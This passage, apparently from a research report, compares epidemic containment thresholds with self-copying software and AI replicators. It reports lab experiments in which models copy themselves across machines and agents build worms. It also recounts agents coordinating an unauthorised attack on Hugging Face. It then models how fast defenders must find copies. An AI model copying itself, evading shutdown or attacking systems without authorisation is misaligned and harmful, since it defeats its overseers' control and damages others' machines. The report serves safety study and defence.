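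A comparison of six countries cannot separate the effects of policy from those of other differences between them. Still, together with the countries that eliminated COVID-19 locally for a time, it is good evidence that the virus's biology did not make early spread inevitable everywhere. However, these countries did far more than isolate sick people. South Korea, for example, tested widely and used digital technology to trace contacts. Governments had to act faster and do more against COVID-19 than against SARS, where simpler measures could make up for a slow start.

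Presymptomatic spread was probably enough to make symptom-based isolation fail if θ was near the middle of the published estimates. The evidence does not show that it was the only sufficient cause, or that COVID-19 would have been contained like SARS without it. Fraser and colleagues attributed the end of SARS to effective measures, moderate transmissibility and low infectiousness before symptoms.

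### What else makes an outbreak controllable

The 2026 review by Thompson and colleagues resulted from a month-long programme in Cambridge in August 2024, with participants from institutions in ten countries. It offers three definitions of "under control" and gives examples of where each might apply.

| Meaning of "under control" | Where it might apply |
|---|---|
| No transmission within a defined area | Ebola outbreaks; COVID-19 elimination in countries such as Australia and New Zealand |
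| R held below 1 | Britain's mpox strategy for 2022 and 2023 |
| Severe cases kept below a set number | Lockdowns to protect hospitals from COVID-19 |

SARS met all three definitions by July 2003, whereas COVID-19 met each of them only in some places and at some times.

The review then groups the factors that affect control by whether they concern the pathogen, the population or the measures. Besides R0 and θ, the pathogen factors are severity, generation time, superspreading, evolution and the setting of the first cases. The two diseases clearly differ in evolution, because the COVID-19 virus kept circulating and produced more transmissible variants. Later failures to contain it are therefore poor evidence about whether containment was possible in January 2020.

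A city setting can both hinder and help containment, because viruses tend to spread faster in cities but patients there may reach a doctor sooner. *Model-Informed Risk Assessment and Decision Making for an Emerging Infectious Disease* describes simulated outbreaks in Papua New Guinea. In sparsely populated rural areas, finding a high proportion of cases was likely to bring an outbreak under control. In the capital, Port Moresby, people also had to change their behaviour, and in some scenarios health workers had to detect the first case early. Season matters too, and both SARS and COVID-19 began to spread around the start of winter, when other infections cause similar symptoms.

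The population factors include whether people follow the rules, whether authorities coordinate their actions and whether poorer people can afford to stay at home. A large response is also easier to justify against a severe disease than against a milder one with the same R0 and θ.

Isolation and tracing depend most on an early start, because they can fail once there are more cases than the tracers, tests or isolation rooms can handle. Masks and limits on gatherings depend less on the size of the outbreak, but they affect many more people.

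Thompson and colleagues keep R0 and θ as their rule of thumb, but do not rank the other factors or estimate how much each contributed to COVID-19. *Interventions targeting non-symptomatic cases can be important to prevent local outbreaks* models surveillance that looks for infected people without symptoms, to make imported cases less likely to start an outbreak.

### Mpox in 2022: presymptomatic spread and falling cases

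Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, spread to more than 110 countries in 2022, mainly through sexual contact between men. A British study of 2,746 cases estimated that 53% of transmission happened before symptoms began, and detected transmission up to four days beforehand, according to AFP's *Monkeypox mostly spreads before symptoms appear* (2022). Yet cases in Europe and North America began to fall in July and August 2022.

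The evidence for presymptomatic spread of monkeypox was suggestive but mixed. The British study had detailed records for only 13 linked patients, ten of whom showed transmission before symptoms. Jake Dunning, an infectious disease researcher at Oxford, called the analysis robust but not definitive in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at monkeypox transmission before symptoms appear*. He wanted studies that followed exposed people with daily symptom diaries and frequent swabs.

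Estimates from elsewhere differ on whether mpox transmission occurs, on average, before or after the infector's symptoms begin. *Serial Interval and Incubation Period Estimates of Monkeypox Virus Infection* reports an average serial interval of 8.5 days and an average incubation period of 5.6 days in American data, which puts transmission an average of 2.9 days after symptoms began. *Exploring the epidemiological characteristics of Mpox in the Arab Gulf countries* puts the average at 1.14 days before symptoms, with about 61% of transmission presymptomatic, but warns that assumptions in the original dataset may have raised that share.

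Under the 2004 rule, isolation alone would have failed if the British estimate was right. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026) pooled published estimates in *Dynamics of global mpox epidemics, 1970–2025* and found an average R of 2.66 for the type of virus behind the 2022 outbreak. With θ at 0.53, perfect isolation would leave R at 1.41. If isolation was 75% effective, R would be 1.72, and other measures or immunity would have to prevent 42% of the remaining transmission to bring R down to 1.

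Many men did change their behaviour. *The role of vaccination and public awareness in forecasts of Mpox incidence* estimates that Britain's reproduction number, not counting immunity, had fallen by about 40% just before WHO declared an international emergency on 23 July. But it was still about 3 among men who have sex with men, so by that analysis immunity must also have helped to bring cases down.

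The few men who have very many partners tend to catch mpox early, so immunity can build up quickly among them. *Accumulation of Immunity in Heavy-Tailed Sexual Contact Networks Shapes Mpox Outbreak Sizes* calculates that an epidemic could begin to decline after infecting less than 1% of sexually active men who have sex with men, even if nobody changed their behaviour.

Researchers still disagree about how much immunity, behaviour and vaccination each contributed. *Behavior change and infection induced immunity led to the decline* (Gubela, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated the Berlin outbreak using surveys of men's partners and behaviour. The simulation could not reproduce the case numbers well if men changed their behaviour only after a diagnosis. The paper concluded that earlier changes in behaviour and immunity from infection ended the outbreak, and that vaccination had little effect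 on the decline. Lin and colleagues pooled modelling studies and found that behaviour change and vaccination together prevented about 55% of cases, and vaccination alone about 24%. The results varied widely, and all came from four high-income countries.

Mpox is therefore consistent with the rule, which applies only to isolation, because outbreaks can also decline in other ways. It also shows that a high θ does not have to lead to a lockdown. Men at risk could cut much of the transmission by changing one kind of contact, whereas COVID-19 spread through ordinary conversation, work and family life. Cases fell, but mpox was not contained. Berlin recorded no cases in the first half of 2023, but occasional cases returned in August. In 2024, a surge of mpox in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo led WHO to declare a second emergency, which lasted until September 2025.

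### H5N1: a model of farm workers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has infected dairy cows in the United States since at least March 2024. It has also infected people, but it does not yet spread steadily from person to person. In *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations*, Avkan, Gokool and colleagues (2025) simulated what might happen if it began to, among people in Britain who work with birds. They used a survey in which respondents, mostly poultry farmers, reported an average of 4.64 contacts a day.

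In the main scenario, 40% of infected people never developed symptoms, and tracers found 40% of the contacts of those with symptoms. Traced contacts isolated on the day they fell ill. Infected people could transmit the virus from one day before symptoms began, but most transmission happened several days after. With an R0 of 1.1, these measures reduced the average outbreak from 41 cases to 7. The largest simulated outbreak fell from 5,705 cases to fewer than 1,000.

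The result looks encouraging partly because the assumed R0 is low. At 1.1, measures need to prevent only about 9% of transmission to stop an outbreak growing. In the main scenario, at most 24% of infected people (40% of 60%) are traced and develop symptoms. Even if none of them infected anyone, the same programme could not bring R below 1 for a strain with an R0 above about 1.3.

Avkan and colleagues also varied the asymptomatic share from 0 to 100%, because there are too few confirmed human cases to estimate it well. When the share was low, even modest tracing kept the average outbreak below ten cases. Tracing became less effective as the share rose. This agrees with the 2004 rule but does not test it independently, because in both, people isolate only if they develop symptoms. A real test would require an outbreak, and the asymptomatic share would be one of the first things to measure.

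## 1988 to 2026: Self-copying software and AI, and how soon it was noticed

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. As with an infectious disease, each affected machine can affect others, and technicians can isolate a machine only once they know something is wrong with it. An AI replicator is an AI system that sets up running copies of itself without a person's approval. A worm that carries an AI model can also be an AI replicator. The model can work out what to do on an unfamiliar machine, whereas an ordinary worm follows fixed instructions.

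To copy itself completely, an AI system has to transfer its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, often tens of gigabytes), its instructions and the software that lets it run commands, and then start the copy. *Personality self-replicators* describes a lighter kind of replicator. Agents such as OpenClaw consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends questions to a model, which can be hosted elsewhere. Such an agent needs to copy only its text files, but its copies depend more on outside resources.

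AI systems can also write worms without copying themselves. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a simulated test in which several agents, unaware of each other, each had to translate the same software into a different programming language. When they detected conflicting changes, they created self-replicating malware within four hours to attack their rivals. Such malware is a worm, but it is an AI replicator only if it also sets up copies of the AI.

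Worms and AI replicators both have a silent period, the time a running copy can keep copying itself before someone finds it. This corresponds to the time before symptoms in an infected person.

### Fast worms and slow worms

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm on the internet. It copied itself repeatedly onto machines it had already reached, until many became too slow to use. Administrators noticed within hours, and within about 12 hours a team at Berkeley had circulated steps to slow the worm down. The usual estimate of 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, was little more than a guess.

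Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was much faster. David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. At that rate, one infection would become 75,000 in 2.3 minutes. Growth slowed when the worm's own traffic began to fill the networks, but within ten minutes Slammer had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect, at least 75,000 in all. It contained no code meant to do damage, but the traffic from its copying put cash machines out of service and disrupted flights.

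The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008. Researchers who ran decoy computers recorded it within about a day, but many owners of infected machines noticed nothing because their computers usually kept working. By mid-January 2009 it had reached an estimated nine million machines, and Microsoft still found it on 1.7 million in the last quarter of 2011. Many copies therefore ran for months or years after experts had discovered the worm. The silent period refers to individual copies, so it can be long even when the worm itself is well known.

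Stuxnet, which targeted equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, spread for about a year before anyone identified it. The security company Symantec dated the first widespread version to June 2009. A Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet in June 2010, after a customer in Iran reported computers that kept restarting. By late September 2010 it had reached about 100,000 machines. Symantec later identified an older version, in circulation by November 2007, with fewer ways to spread.

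| Worm | Began spreading | Machines reached | When people noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | November 1988 | Roughly 6,000 | Within hours | Machines became too slow to use |
| Slammer | January 2003 | At least 75,000 in about ten minutes | Almost at once | Overloaded networks |
| Conficker | November 2008 | About nine million in two months | Researchers within about a day; many owners much later | Researchers' decoy computers |
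| Stuxnet | June 2009 | About 100,000 in 15 months | After about a year | Computers that kept restarting |

Morris and Slammer were noticed because they copied themselves so fast that they disrupted the machines and networks they used. Stuxnet reached a similar number of machines to Slammer, but over 15 months, and its copying put no noticeable load on networks. A worm can also be noticed because of what it does after arriving. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how WannaCry encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. WannaCry's victims saw a demand for payment on their screens, so they would have noticed it however slowly it spread.

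The table is a small sample of four worms, and it can only include worms that somebody eventually noticed. The known cases therefore probably make silent periods look shorter than they are.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

There are better statistics on intruders in general, most of whom are people breaking into a network without a worm. The security company Mandiant publishes the median time intruders spent inside a network before they were detected, based on the cases it investigates each year. The median was 416 days in 2011. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 10 days from Mandiant's 2024 report, which covers 2023. The median for 2024 was 11 days.

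In 2024, organisations learned of intrusions soonest when the intruders announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom. The median was 5 days in those cases, 10 days when the organisation discovered the intrusion itself, and 26 days when an outsider, such as the police or a security company, had to tell it.

Half of the detected intrusions lasted longer than the 11-day median, which excludes intrusions that nobody detected and those that organisations handled without calling Mandiant. The median has fallen since 2011 partly because ransom attacks, in which the attackers announce themselves, have become more common. An AI replicator that made no demands and caused no disruption might therefore go unnoticed for longer than the median. But running a large model takes a lot of computing power, so the replicator could be noticed sooner than a human intruder.

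### 2024 and 2025: Copying with access already granted

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone can download, had copied themselves when told to. A copy counted as successful if it worked like the original, ran separately from it and kept running. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), succeeded in five of ten trials. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, succeeded in nine.

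The models already had access to the machine, so they mainly had to copy files, start programs and deal with errors. The Fudan team later achieved a 70% success rate with a smaller Qwen model of 32 billion parameters, which also had direct access to the target.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that separately test the parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up copies on other computers and keeping them running. They tested five leading models and found that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, although the models succeeded at many of the parts. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A model that succeeds at separate tasks may still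 be unable to complete them in sequence, because one failed step is enough to prevent a copy.

By the end of 2025, scores on the Institute's self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, but the Institute had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously.

Other researchers did see such attempts, in situations designed to encourage them. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of computers and came under operational pressure. The main experiments of 2026 tested only whether models could copy themselves, not whether they tended to. In each experiment, a person told the first copy to spread, and the researchers measured how far the AI got without further help.

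### May 2026: A chain of three copies

Air and colleagues carried out their experiments for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. Unlike the Fudan models, theirs had to gain access to the target computer before copying anything to it. A run counted as successful if the new copy answered requests.

The Qwen models copied their own weights. The weights of Claude and GPT models are not public, so these models had to install a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results still measure the skill that self-copying requires. Some models often refused the task, so the table gives success rates with and without refusals.

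| Model | Copied | Successes, excluding refusals | Rate, excluding refusals | Rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
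| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The Claude models improved from 6% to 81% in nine months. The ranking of the Qwen models is less certain. The smaller model succeeded in 33% of 48 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 47%, so it may not be better than the larger model, which succeeded in 19%. Most failures came after the model gained control of the target. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%.

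The team then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. Nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment, when the last copy could still have continued.

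That time is from one successful chain, so it shows how fast copying can be but not how often it works. The best evidence on reliability comes from separate tests of the larger Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded 19% of the time at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, and success at one step did not affect the next, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three. But a copy that fails can try again, and at 9% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give about a 60% chance of at least one success.

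Each copy in the chain also made only one more and then stopped. In epidemiological terms, the reproduction number was 1 by design, and the 54 minutes corresponds to the generation time. The experiment did not measure how many copies each one would make if left running.

Air and colleagues report that copying generally took 30 to 60 minutes and compare this with Mandiant's median detection time of 10 days. At 54 minutes each, that would be long enough for about 270 copies in succession. But the copying times come from a laboratory network that was much easier to move through than the real networks behind Mandiant's figure. Each target had one deliberate weakness, no defences and a processor powerful enough to run the model, and the researchers gave every copy the address of its next target. Few computers on the internet have such a processor, and Air and colleagues think that finding suitable,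 vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly likened such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research was valuable, but that even medium monitoring of a company's network might make the results look far less alarming. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, believes the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiment included no monitoring, so it cannot settle this disagreement.

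### June 2026: Seven days on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, tested a worm in conditions closer to a real network. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, and they released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including office computers, servers and household devices. They ran the test 15 times, for seven days each time.

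On average the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. It reached half the network in about five days. Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but several copies ran at once, and when one copy failed, others repeatedly attacked the same machine. The longest chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two runs.

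That is about 1.4 days per generation along the longest chain, compared with 54 minutes in the Palisade experiment. The difference is to be expected, because the Toronto worm had to explore a mixed network and find a different weakness on each machine, while Palisade's copies already had their next target. The Toronto figure is also an average over whole runs, including failed attempts, whereas Palisade timed a successful chain.

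Growth was linear at first, with the worm reaching roughly the same number of new machines each day. It reached half the network in five days, or about 3.3 new machines a day, and the final total implies about 2 a day after that. Guan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the worm nearing the limit of the network, when only the more difficult machines were left.

Unlike an unchecked epidemic, the worm did not grow exponentially from the start, possibly because the network was too small. Five doublings from a single machine are enough to fill a network of this size, so the copies would soon have been competing for the same targets. If that was the reason, the worm might grow exponentially on a larger network. Alternatively, a few copies may have caused most of the spread, as in superspreading, in which case a larger network might not change the pattern as much.

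The worm might also spread more slowly than these timings suggest if an attacker started with a single suitable machine. To run several experiments in parallel, the team let all copies share a pool of processors, so the worm did not have to set up its own model on each powerful machine. The team tested that setup separately, and it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

The team had put at least one weakness in every machine, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or other tools for detecting intruders. But the researchers also deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect. Nobody was looking for the worm, and each run ended after seven days as planned, so the experiment gives a rate of spread on an undefended network but no information about the silent period.

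Estimating the real risk from results like these is difficult. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* drew on a small group of experts, and describes all of its estimates as highly uncertain because of the group's size and the fragmentary evidence. It still concludes that there is an initial case for AI companies to test their models for this ability. The experts disagreed about which model release policies would reduce the risk most.

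### October 2026: Small models and household devices

The Palisade and Toronto experiments both relied on powerful processors, which limits where an AI replicator could run. On 12 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published research on whether much cheaper hardware might be enough. According to *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), small models may be months away from being able to replicate on internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes.

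The research tested parts of the process separately. In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

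Another experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. The researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each and didn't individually have enough memory for the whole model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, usually a little less than a word) per second, or roughly 18 words a minute. At that speed, an agent that needed to write 1,000 tokens to plan its next steps would take about 43 minutes.

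The copying experiment used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the full cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits the researchers acknowledged. The simulated devices required no login, so the success rate is an upper bound on the rate in practice. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it. The researchers expected a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate, but called this a rough estimate.

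Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux software project, argued that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed, by telling the programs to spread and leaving the target machines open, and that it still failed to demonstrate the headline claim. He is right that no model replicated itself on household devices. The television boxes ran a model without copying it, and the copying took place on simulated devices that did not run the model directing it. But Zhou and Freeman claimed only that small models might soon be able to do this. The experiments support part of that claim by showing that the individual steps are mostly within reach. The estimate of how soon a small model could combine them rests on the forecast, which is the least certain part of the research.

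Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to have a doubling time of days, but they could not measure this because no small model completed the cycle. They are also concerned that it would be hard to shut down. A company can switch off a model in its own data centre, but no one controls all the devices on which a downloaded model might run. Such slow copying would strain networks less than Slammer did, so network disruption would be a less reliable warning.

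### July 2026: The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although no one had told them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to take a test of hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated from each other. The nonprofit evaluator METR later sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI to study what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

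The first message on the main board appeared on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, less than three days after the first message. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the attack then wound down. Activity on the board dropped sharply towards the end of 13 July, by which time the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

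These dates show that the unauthorised activity lasted about five days, but not how long it went unnoticed. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry, and METR does not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. Someone could have noticed before then or only afterwards.

The number of participants rose because agents discovered the board and because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Neither involved a model copying itself, so the incident is not a known case of an AI replicator. It is, however, evidence that AI agents can coordinate an attack over several days without authorisation.

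## 2024 to 2026: Applying the rule to AI that copies itself unnoticed

AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and escaped from the environments meant to hold them. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) describes a full escape, in which an AI system keeps running beyond anyone's control, as still hypothetical in October 2026. Fraser and colleagues could estimate R0 and θ for SARS from patients' records, but no such records exist for AI replicators. The 2004 threshold therefore applies to them only by analogy. It can show which quantities would determine whether the copies die out, but nobody has measured those quantities outside a laboratory.

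### Cases, symptoms and contacts

Two papers from 2026 help apply the rule to AI. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of AI systems that set up or recruit other systems without permission. They count a system as a member once it is running and can help add others. Copying a model's weights to another machine is not enough, just as inhaling a virus does not by itself make someone a case.

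*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies an epidemic model to a related problem, the spread of unsafe behaviour between agents through shared networks and messages without changing their weights. An agent stops being infectious if it corrects itself or if someone quarantines or resets it.

The table shows which terms these papers cover. The rows marked "analogy" apply the disease terms to AI by reasoning alone, and nobody has tested these analogies.

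| In an epidemic | For an AI replicator | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A running AI system that can help to set up more | Crawley and Tanaka |
| Transmission | Another such system starts running | Crawley and Tanaka |
| Symptom | Anything that leads someone to recognise the copy, such as odd network traffic or an unexplained bill for computing power | Analogy |
| Time before symptoms | The silent period | Analogy |
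| Isolation | Disconnecting, resetting or shutting down the copy | Partly *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* |
| Contact | A machine or account that the copy has reached | Partly *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* |
| Contact tracing | Using a discovered copy's records to find the copies it made and the one that made it | Analogy |

Symptoms are the hardest of these to translate. A patient feels a fever whether or not a doctor is present. A copy running on somebody's server may cause heavy traffic, but that is a useful sign only if someone monitors the server and suspects the cause. The same copy might go unnoticed for a day on a company network and for a year on a television box. The people who run the machines can therefore shorten this silent period by watching more closely. The nearest equivalent with COVID-19 was testing people who felt well.

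### How many copies one copy makes

Suppose a running copy makes λ (lambda) further copies a day on average. Suppose also that defenders find and remove copies at a constant rate of δ (delta) a day, so that the average silent period is 1/δ days. The number of copies that one copy makes before its removal is then:

R = λ × 1/δ = λ/δ

The copies die out only if R is below 1, which means defenders have to find the average copy in less time than a copy takes to make another.

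Crawley and Tanaka reach the same condition for AI systems that work independently. In their model, the population grows if the systems added in each round of attempts outnumber those lost in the same time. Losses include systems that run out of computing budget, lose access to a machine, or are discovered and shut down.

The numbers in the next table are illustrative. They assume that a copy makes another every five days on average, so λ is 0.2.

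| Average silent period | Copies each copy makes | Number of running copies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.8 | Halves every 14 days |
| 5 days | 1.0 | Stays level on average |
| 10 days | 2.0 | Doubles every 7 days |
| 14 days | 2.8 | Doubles every 5.4 days |
| 30 days | 6.0 | Doubles every 4.2 days |

If no copies were removed, their number would double every 3.5 days, which fits the doubling time of "days" that Zhou and Freeman expect on household devices. If copies could instead keep up the Palisade chain's pace of 54 minutes per copy, defenders would have to find copies within that time on average.

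The silent period in the formula has to be a mean, but the best-known statistics on intruders are medians. Mandiant's median for 2024 was 11 days. If discovery is equally likely every day, a median of 11 days corresponds to a mean of about 16, which raises R from 2.2 to 3.2. The gap can be much larger. Suppose defenders find 90% of copies after two days, but the other 10% run for 100 days on machines that nobody checks. Using the median of two days would give an R of 0.4, but the mean is 11.8 days, so R is 2.4. The copies that run for 100 days make 85% of all new copies.

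A copy can keep spreading after it is discovered until someone removes it, so a day's delay in deciding what to do does as much harm as a day's delay in noticing it. If the average silent period is four days and getting permission to disconnect the machine takes another day and a half, the copy has 5.5 days to spread and R is 1.1.

With R at 2.8, a single copy and all its descendants would die out by chance about 36% of the time under these assumptions. With ten copies in different places, the chance of this happening to all ten is about one in 30,000.

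### Tracing the copies

Suppose each discovery also allows investigators to remove a share q of the copies that the discovered one has made, before those copies make any of their own. This lowers R to:

R = (λ/δ) × (1 − q)

If the silent period is 14 days, R falls below 1 only when q is above 1 − 1/2.8, or about 64%. The copies die out without any tracing if the silent period is four days.

Reaching 64% would be difficult, because many of the copies have had time to copy themselves by the time of discovery. The chance that investigators discover the first copy before one of its offspring makes another is δ/(λ + δ), or about 26% with a 14-day silent period. To reach the target, investigators therefore need to remove the copies they can trace directly from a discovery and also find the copies of those copies.

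Fraser and colleagues' simple model of perfect, immediate tracing gives a similar result. Tracing direct offspring doubles the rate at which copies are stopped, so R falls from 2.8 to 1.4, and defenders can tolerate a silent period of ten days instead of five.

Machines, unlike patients, can record every connection they make. Where the records survive, investigators could follow a line of copies through several generations in an afternoon. They could also trace a newly discovered copy back to its source. In the example with the neglected machines, copies that ran for 100 days made 85% of all copies, so the source is probably one of these long-running copies, which matter most. But such a search may cross many companies and countries, and each may have to agree to hand over its records.

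### Sixty days without a search

If removal continues at rate δ, the average number of copies after t days is:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((λ − δ)t)

Crawley and Tanaka's equation has the same form. If nobody looks, δ is zero, and one copy becomes e^(0.2 × 60), or about 163,000 copies, in 60 days.

As with a disease, that figure depends heavily on timing, which is random in the formula. If every copy took exactly five days to make each new one, the number of copies would double every five days and reach 4,096.

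| What happens during the 60 days | Average number of copies at the end |
|---|---|
| Nobody looks; copying takes five days on average | About 163,000 |
| Nobody looks; copying takes exactly five days | 4,096 |
| Average silent period of 14 days | About 2,200 |
| Average silent period of 4 days | Fewer than one |

The last two rows also assume that copying takes five days on average, with random timing. None of the four rows accounts for a shortage of suitable machines, so the largest number is best read as an upper limit under these assumptions.

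Suppose defenders then start a search that finds the average copy in four days. R is 0.8 from then on, but the number of copies shrinks by only about 5% a day and would take about 240 days to fall from 163,000 to one. Defenders would have to remove about 41,000 copies a day at first, and if they could not keep up, the silent period would grow longer and R would rise again. COVID-19 overwhelmed contact tracers in the same way. A search that finds the average copy in two days would finish in about 40 days. Starting the slower search a week earlier would leave a quarter as many copies to remove but shorten the search by only about four weeks.

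### Copies do not recover

Most people clear the SARS or COVID-19 virus within weeks, so even without treatment each patient infects a limited number of others. A running AI system, by contrast, stops only if someone removes it or if it loses the machine, account or money it depends on. A copy that nobody removes can go on copying, so R0 has no fixed value and θ cannot be a share of a total that has no limit. The product R0 × θ, which is the number of transmissions before anyone recognises the case, still carries over from the 2004 rule. For an AI replicator, that number is λ/δ.

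It also means that a few unreachable copies can defeat an otherwise successful search. Suppose R is 0.8 for nearly all copies, but one runs on a device that nobody will ever check. That copy makes a new one every five days, and each new copy starts a chain that averages five copies before dying out. Defenders would keep finding small outbreaks as long as the device lasted. A patient who stayed infectious for years would have a similar effect.

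Removing a copy does not make a machine immune unless someone also fixes the weakness that let the copy in. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects how malicious instructions can spread between AI agents that have no immunity. In each cycle, an infected agent reaches five others, and 40% to 84% of the attempts succeed, depending on the underlying model. Operators can clean an infected agent, but it can catch the instructions again.

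If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the ratio of spread to clean-up is between 21 and 32, and about 95% of agents end up infected even with the most resistant model. By the same formula, cleaning half of the infected agents per cycle would lower the ratio to between about 1.6 and 2.4, and roughly 37% of agents would be infected at any time with the most resistant model. The projection is about a different kind of spread from self-copying, and its contact rate is an assumption, but it shows why an outbreak may continue despite a large improvement in clean-up if machines can be reinfected.

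### One discovery can reveal many copies

Diagnosing one SARS patient made other patients easier to recognise only if they had been in contact with that patient. Finding one copy of an AI replicator could help much more, because copies may share files or patterns of activity. A security company may be able to use that copy to derive a signature, a description that lets software recognise the others. A new diagnostic test does the same for a disease, but laboratories had to manufacture COVID-19 tests in large numbers, whereas a signature costs almost nothing to distribute.

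Discovering a flaw in a worm can sometimes stop the whole outbreak. According to GovAI's report on computer worms, WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted the attack after seven hours. That was luck, and the next worm may not have such a flaw.

A signature also works only on machines that run software to look for it. Conficker stayed on many machines for years after researchers identified it. A single search also has only a temporary effect, like Slovakia's rounds of mass testing. If a search removed 99% of 163,000 copies, about 1,600 would be left, and with an average silent period of 14 days, they would grow back to 163,000 in about five weeks. To prevent that, defenders would have to keep searching, and the signature would have to keep matching new copies.

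### Computing power limits copies and exposes them

A virus can reproduce in almost anyone without immunity, but an AI model needs a machine with enough memory and processing power, and few machines can run the largest models. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than five trillion parameters, which would take up about five terabytes even at one byte each. A model that size would have to run in a data centre, where its developer or the building's owner can watch it and switch it off.

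Smaller models can run in more places, but they still need hardware. In Anthropic's experiment, one copy of a 26-billion-parameter model took up 15 television boxes. At that rate, 4,096 copies would need about 61,000 boxes and 163,000 copies would need about 2.4 million. A copy spread over many devices also stops working when one goes offline, unless it can replace the missing part. If each box has a 1% chance of being unplugged on a given day, the chance that at least one of the 15 goes offline that day is 14%.

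Copies would also take longer to find new hosts as suitable machines ran out, so λ would fall, much as R falls in an epidemic when more people become immune. The Toronto worm slowed in this way on its network of 33 machines. Nobody knows how many machines on the internet are both powerful enough and open to attack, and the number changes every time a smaller model becomes capable of the task. Air and colleagues expect containment to become much harder once replication works on cheap hardware.

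### Copies that work together

People with SARS did not become more infectious because other people had it too. AI systems might become better at spreading as their number grows, if they share discoveries and divide up the work. Crawley and Tanaka explore this with a model in which each new member improves the group's chance of success:

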